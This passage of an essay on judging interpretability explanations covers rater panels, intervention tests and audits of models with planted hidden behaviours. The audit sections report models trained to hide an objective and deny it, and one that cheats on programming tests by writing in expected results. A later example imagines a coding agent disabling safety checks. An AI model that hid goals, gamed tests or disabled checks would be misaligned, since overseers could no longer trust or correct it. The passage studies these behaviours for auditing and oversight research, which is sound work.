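| Majority of all 30 raters | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Share of the 30 raters who say yes | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Teachers only | 0.69 | 0.69 |
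| Pupils only | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Both features have a majority score of 0.69, but the scores by group show that the first label works perfectly for pupils and would mislead teachers, who would think the feature ignores replies like "Fine." Teachers need a longer label, such as "insults and curt one-word replies", which would score 1.00 with both groups if both can recognise a curt reply. The second label fails for both groups, so the researcher should look for a different explanation or check whether the feature mixes unrelated things.

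The main cost is extra raters. At Oikarinen and colleagues' prices, having two panels from each of four groups score 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations would cost about $17,000.

Researchers also have to choose which groups to compare, and they may miss the difference that matters, such as the one between native speakers and newcomers to the language. Small panels also produce false alarms. A researcher who compares two groups on ten features at the usual 5% threshold has about a 40% chance of finding at least one difference where none exists.

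### Keeping every answer and choosing the raters

Researchers can put off choosing groups by publishing every rater's answers, with an anonymous number and some background details for each person. Anyone can regroup the answers later. This adds almost nothing to the cost of the ratings, but measuring disagreement accurately takes many raters. With three raters, the share of yes votes can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. Even with 30, a share of one third has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

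Publishing the full distribution doesn't settle which explanation to use, because the score based on the share of yes votes (0.88 for the first label) fits neither teachers nor pupils. It also creates a privacy risk, because background details could identify one of ten pupils at a school.

A third option is to choose raters to match the people an explanation is for. If teachers will use the label to decide when to overrule the model, their score of 0.69 is the relevant one. If the school shows the label to pupils whose messages it has hidden, the pupils' score matters more. This needs only one panel. T-FIX similarly lets researchers swap one list of expert criteria for another.

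Choosing raters who resemble the users works less well for a general-purpose model, whose explanations may have many audiences. Such raters may also share the users' mistakes. If every teacher wrongly assumes that the model ignores punctuation, a panel of teachers may accept explanations that omit its effect.

All three methods still depend on people recognising a concept. They wouldn't help with a feature that no group can recognise, because every group's score would be low.

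### Predicting what a change will do

An explanation of what a feature does implies a prediction about what changing the feature will do. Researchers can write the prediction down, make the change and count the results. Suppose the school's model hides 90% of insults and 80% of curt replies. A teacher who reads the explanation "hostile messages" would expect switching off the feature to affect only the insults. If the two figures fall to 20% and 10%, the teacher's expectation was wrong, and researchers can establish this without agreeing on what "hostile" means.

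Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, ran a test of this kind on AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program. They first found directions in its activations that stood for known chess ideas. They then moved an activation $z$ towards one of these directions, $v$:

$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

$\alpha$ sets how far to move and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added direction. Each idea had 100 puzzles that required it. Strengthening an idea could help AlphaZero solve more of that idea's puzzles, and the gain was largest for ideas whose directions had identified them most accurately in earlier tests. The puzzles had known solutions, so no rater had to judge the moves, although people had sorted the puzzles by idea.

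Pierucci and colleagues recommend comparisons with random directions, checks on fresh data, and checks that a language model still writes fluently after the change. They also warn against assuming that setting a feature to zero removes what it represents.

These tests use computing time instead of raters. They can miss a feature's role if the model can reach the same result another way, and a large change can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the explanation.

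Someone also has to choose which effects to measure. Pierucci and colleagues point out that the effect can be anything measurable, such as whether the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a". Everyone would agree on how to count that, but few people would care about the result. Effects that people care about, such as greater politeness, usually need a judge.

Human judgement can also re-enter the scoring when researchers validate a system that describes effects. Liu and colleagues compared their system's scores with the ratings of two SAE researchers, who hadn't seen those scores. The system's pass-or-fail decisions matched each researcher's on more than 92% of 40 features. This is evidence that the system agrees with specialists about which accounts are plausible, but it doesn't show whether the accounts' predictions come true.

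### Functions with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real model's features in advance. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by writing more than 2,000 functions and asking language models to work out what each one does. One kind of function returns a country's capital, except for countries in South America, where it returns "undefined". Others do arithmetic, rearrange letters or measure how closely a word relates to a subject. The language model can test any inputs before it answers.

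If the answer is code, a program runs it alongside the real function and compares the results. If the answer is in words, another language model reads it and picks which example came from the function in each of ten sets of three.

GPT-4, the best model tested, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but comparing the two scoring methods is still useful. On functions that rearrange letters, GPT-4's code passed 23% of the time, while its descriptions of the same kind of function scored 82% when a language model judged them. Guessing would score 33%. Schwettmann and colleagues note that vague or slightly inaccurate descriptions do better on the test with three examples. The same can happen when human raters choose between two photographs.

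Scoring does depend on concepts when the functions are about subjects. Schwettmann and colleagues took the subjects from Wikidata, a public database, and used a language model called Vicuna to compute how closely each word relates to a subject. For "road transport", the function returns 0.98 for "bus", 0.54 for "scooter", 0.41 for "bicycle" and 0.13 for "train". The correct answers therefore depend on Vicuna's concept boundaries. When the researchers checked Vicuna's scores, words that people had linked to a subject averaged 0.85, and words linked to other subjects averaged 0.08. This is good evidence that the scores match people's judgments in clear cases, but not that they do in borderline ones like "bicycle".

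The arithmetic functions don't have this problem, but they are unlike the features that raters disagree about. People wrote every function, so each has a fairly short description, and FIND can't test how a method would handle a feature without one.

### Audits of planted behaviours

Researchers have extended the idea of a known answer to whole language models. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective without revealing it, then asked teams that didn't know the objective to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

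Audits by people are hard to repeat, because a person who has already searched for an objective knows the answer the second time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor. The agent is tested on 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, with one copy for each combination of 14 planted behaviours, two methods of planting them and two methods of training the model not to confess. The agent questions a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses. An LLM judge decides whether any of them matches the planted behaviour.

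The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continues as plain text instead of as a chat. Tools that read the model's activations did worse than the best tools that didn't, and SAEs helped little overall.

SAEs did help with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of that model, the agent found the behaviour in eight of 16 runs with an SAE and in one of 16 without. Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE labels mentioned the format of competitive programming problems. They were relevant and easy to understand, but the agent couldn't work out what to ask next, so it asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

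These results are not a fair test of features that people can't name. The SAE tool used a language model to discard places in the text where the active features had no common theme, on the grounds that these were probably noise. That step could have removed an important feature that fitted no theme. The researchers also used an existing SAE for the original Llama model, and that SAE may have had no feature for a behaviour they added later.

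Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, scored explanations by how well they predicted a model's decisions. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules about ten named facts. For example, a model might violate a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. One language model read ten of a trained model's decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, then wrote a rule to explain the decisions. A second language model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The score was the share of those cases in which the second model's answer matched the trained model's.

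Some of the 720 models had learned to state their rule truthfully, some to give no explanation, and some to confidently state a false rule. When the models were truthful, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. Otherwise, methods that estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the answer raised accuracy by three to five percentage points, while SAEs did not reliably help.

Zhong and colleagues found that most of the unhelpful tools mainly reflected which facts were in the input, not which facts decided the answer. A feature labelled "low oversight" may activate whenever the input describes low oversight, even if oversight has no effect on the model's decision. The label would then correctly describe what activates the feature but would not help predict the decision.

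The researchers also prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

$$0 \le \text{Acc}(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

Here $D$ is the record of past decisions, $V$ is the model's own explanation, $W$ is the tool's output, and $\text{Acc}$ is the best accuracy anyone could reach with them. $I$ is the information $W$ adds about the answer $Y$ to a new case $X$. If the tool adds no information, it can't improve predictions, however convincing its labels look. The limit is loose, since less than a hundredth of a bit would allow a gain of five points in accuracy.

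### Whose behaviours to plant

Every behaviour in AuditBench has a one-line description in English. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by having a language model act it out in conversations or write documents describing it, so their method could not plant a behaviour that nobody can describe.

The choice of behaviours also reflects particular concerns. The list includes flattery, encouraging emotional attachment, inventing citations and favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Researchers in another country might have chosen loyalty to a different government, and someone who shares the planted scepticism about AI regulation might not consider it a fault. What counts as flattery is also unclear. A language model scored answers from 0 to 10 to check that the planting had worked, and its scores for flattery might differ from those of people who expect more formal politeness.

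Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the original Llama model may have faults of its own. An agent that found one would get no credit, because nobody had planted it. They also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training, because narrow training leaves readable traces in a model.

Pando depends less on familiar concepts. It samples its rules at random, so a rule can combine low oversight, no logging and risk above 70, a combination nobody has a word for. But each part of the rule still has an English name, and the score depends on a language model stating the whole rule in words. Having several groups propose behaviours to plant would also help by widening the range of concerns, though somebody would still have to think of each behaviour.

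### Using a feature that nobody can name

In Pierucci and colleagues' sense, researchers can designate a representation only if they can find it again, reproduce its pattern of activity and change it with consistent results. To interpret it, they must also say in human terms what distinction it stands for.

Suppose a coding agent has a feature that nobody can describe. The feature was active during 200 of the agent's last 10,000 actions, including 30 of the 40 in which the agent disabled a safety check. An overseer who reviewed those 200 actions would catch 30 of the 40 cases, whereas reviewing 200 random actions would usually catch one or none. The overseer could also require approval whenever the feature is active, compare its activity in tests and in real use, or switch it off and see whether the agent disables fewer checks.

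Without an interpretation, however, the overseer can't easily predict when the alarm will stop working. The feature may respond to something peculiar to the software project where most of the 40 cases occurred, and it might then miss every case in the next project. The overseer also couldn't give a good reason to a user whose work the alarm interrupted. And somebody had to recognise the 40 cases as worrying before anyone could discover that the feature was useful.

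### Inventing words

People can make up a name for a useful feature that has none, and Hewitt and colleagues argue that this can be safer than borrowing a familiar word. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a unit that tracked whether text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call the model's concept "sentiment-M" instead, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

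They consider the objection that existing words are enough because people can always write a longer description. They accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but point out that it would be awkward to talk about houses, or to form words like "houseboat", without the word "house". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but a weaker one that people need them for understanding, since people have to learn what a new word covers from examples or a description.

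A later set of experiments tested whether a model could supply the description itself. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and trained only the numbers that represent each word. For each word, they used 2,100 examples in which a request for that kind of answer led to, say, a flattering answer, a wrong one or a single sentence. They then asked the model what the word meant, and put its description into new requests in place of the word. The score is the share of the gap that the description closes:

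$$\frac{x - \text{original}}{\text{training} - \text{original}}$$

Here $x$ is the measured result, such as the number of sentences, and the other two terms are the results for the model's normal answers and for the training examples. Across seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap, compared with 83% for long descriptions and 25% for the first synonym the model suggested.

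The model gave "lack" as one of its synonyms for the word that meant a one-sentence answer. A human rater would probably mark that as wrong, but when the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. That is about 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. "Lack" also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model. Both models come from Google, so this is only weak evidence that unrelated models would respond the same way.

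Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words like "lack," which reliably makes a model's answers short even though a person reading it wouldn't learn that. Such words show how far a test against the model can diverge from human agreement. "Lack" passes the test against the model and would fail a test of human agreement, and both results are reasonable.

The long descriptions were partly the work of Gemini, which summarised Gemma's answers to a questionnaire and may sometimes have picked up on their style instead of their content. The researchers suspect this happened with a word for answers that use "like" a lot. The description of that word closed only 32% of the gap.

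People had also chosen nearly all the concepts, so the experiments mostly show that a model can describe human concepts it has learned under a new name. The main exception was a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer, a property people would struggle to recognise by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, acknowledges that nobody yet knows when a model's descriptions of its new words will be accurate.

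### Learning from AlphaZero

People can also learn a concept from examples, without a word for it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of their study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that humans lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

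To find candidates, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences, and looked for a direction in its activations that separated the two. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't know it but could learn it from examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because the directions fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both stages.

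People might still be able to learn the other 983. Many may have been concepts that the earlier version already had, or patterns that applied to only one position.

Each grandmaster solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
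| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this pattern of rises and falls would have a standard error of at least 0.3. Even so, the gain is probably not due to chance.

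It is less certain that the grandmasters learned the specific concepts. No comparison group studied solutions unrelated to the later puzzles, so the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players.

Only AlphaZero's own move counted as correct, so a different move scored nothing even if it was nearly as good. The 2023 version of the study reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. It also describes a grandmaster who apparently failed to learn a concept that involves gaining space while behind in material. The player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected its move in a new position afterwards, because the opponent could try to keep the extra material.

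The study is still some of the best evidence that people can learn concepts that a model developed on its own. It doesn't show that less expert people could learn them, or that every such concept is learnable. AlphaZero also has more in common with human players than its surprising moves might suggest. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read accurately from its activations, although it never saw a human game.

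### Competing claims to set the standard

In the school example, the standard for a good explanation of the first feature could come from the teachers who use it, an expert on language, the pupils whose messages the model hides, or the model's own structure.

The teachers have a claim to have their concepts count because they have to act on the explanation. If it leads them to misjudge which messages will disappear, it has failed them, even if everyone else understands it. But users can be satisfied with a wrong explanation, and may prefer "hostile messages" because it is short and familiar. Testing whether they can predict the model's behaviour would help, though they might still do well on common messages and badly on the rare ones that matter most.

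An expert on how young people write might notice the full stop even if teachers and pupils both missed it. Experts' concepts also have a good claim to count where other people already defer to them, as with elms. But expertise in language doesn't cover this model, which may hide "Fine." for a reason no linguist would recognise. For concepts such as hostility or deception, it is also unclear which experts people should defer to.

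The pupils bear the consequences of the model's mistakes and understand what their messages mean to each other, so they have a strong claim to decide which behaviour needs explaining and whether the model should hide a message at all. But this doesn't give them special knowledge of what the model computes. If they believed it hid messages because of swearing, and it still hid the same messages with the swear words removed, they would be wrong. When a model is widely used, it may also be impossible to consult everyone it affects, and those people may want different things.

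A model's structure determines whether an explanation of it is true, but not which of the countless true statements about it are worth knowing. A complete list of the numbers inside the school's model would be perfectly faithful but useless to a teacher. Even a researcher who tests explanations only against the model has to choose which effects to measure, such as those on insults, curt replies or the letter "a". The teachers and pupils have better reasons than the researcher to care about that choice.
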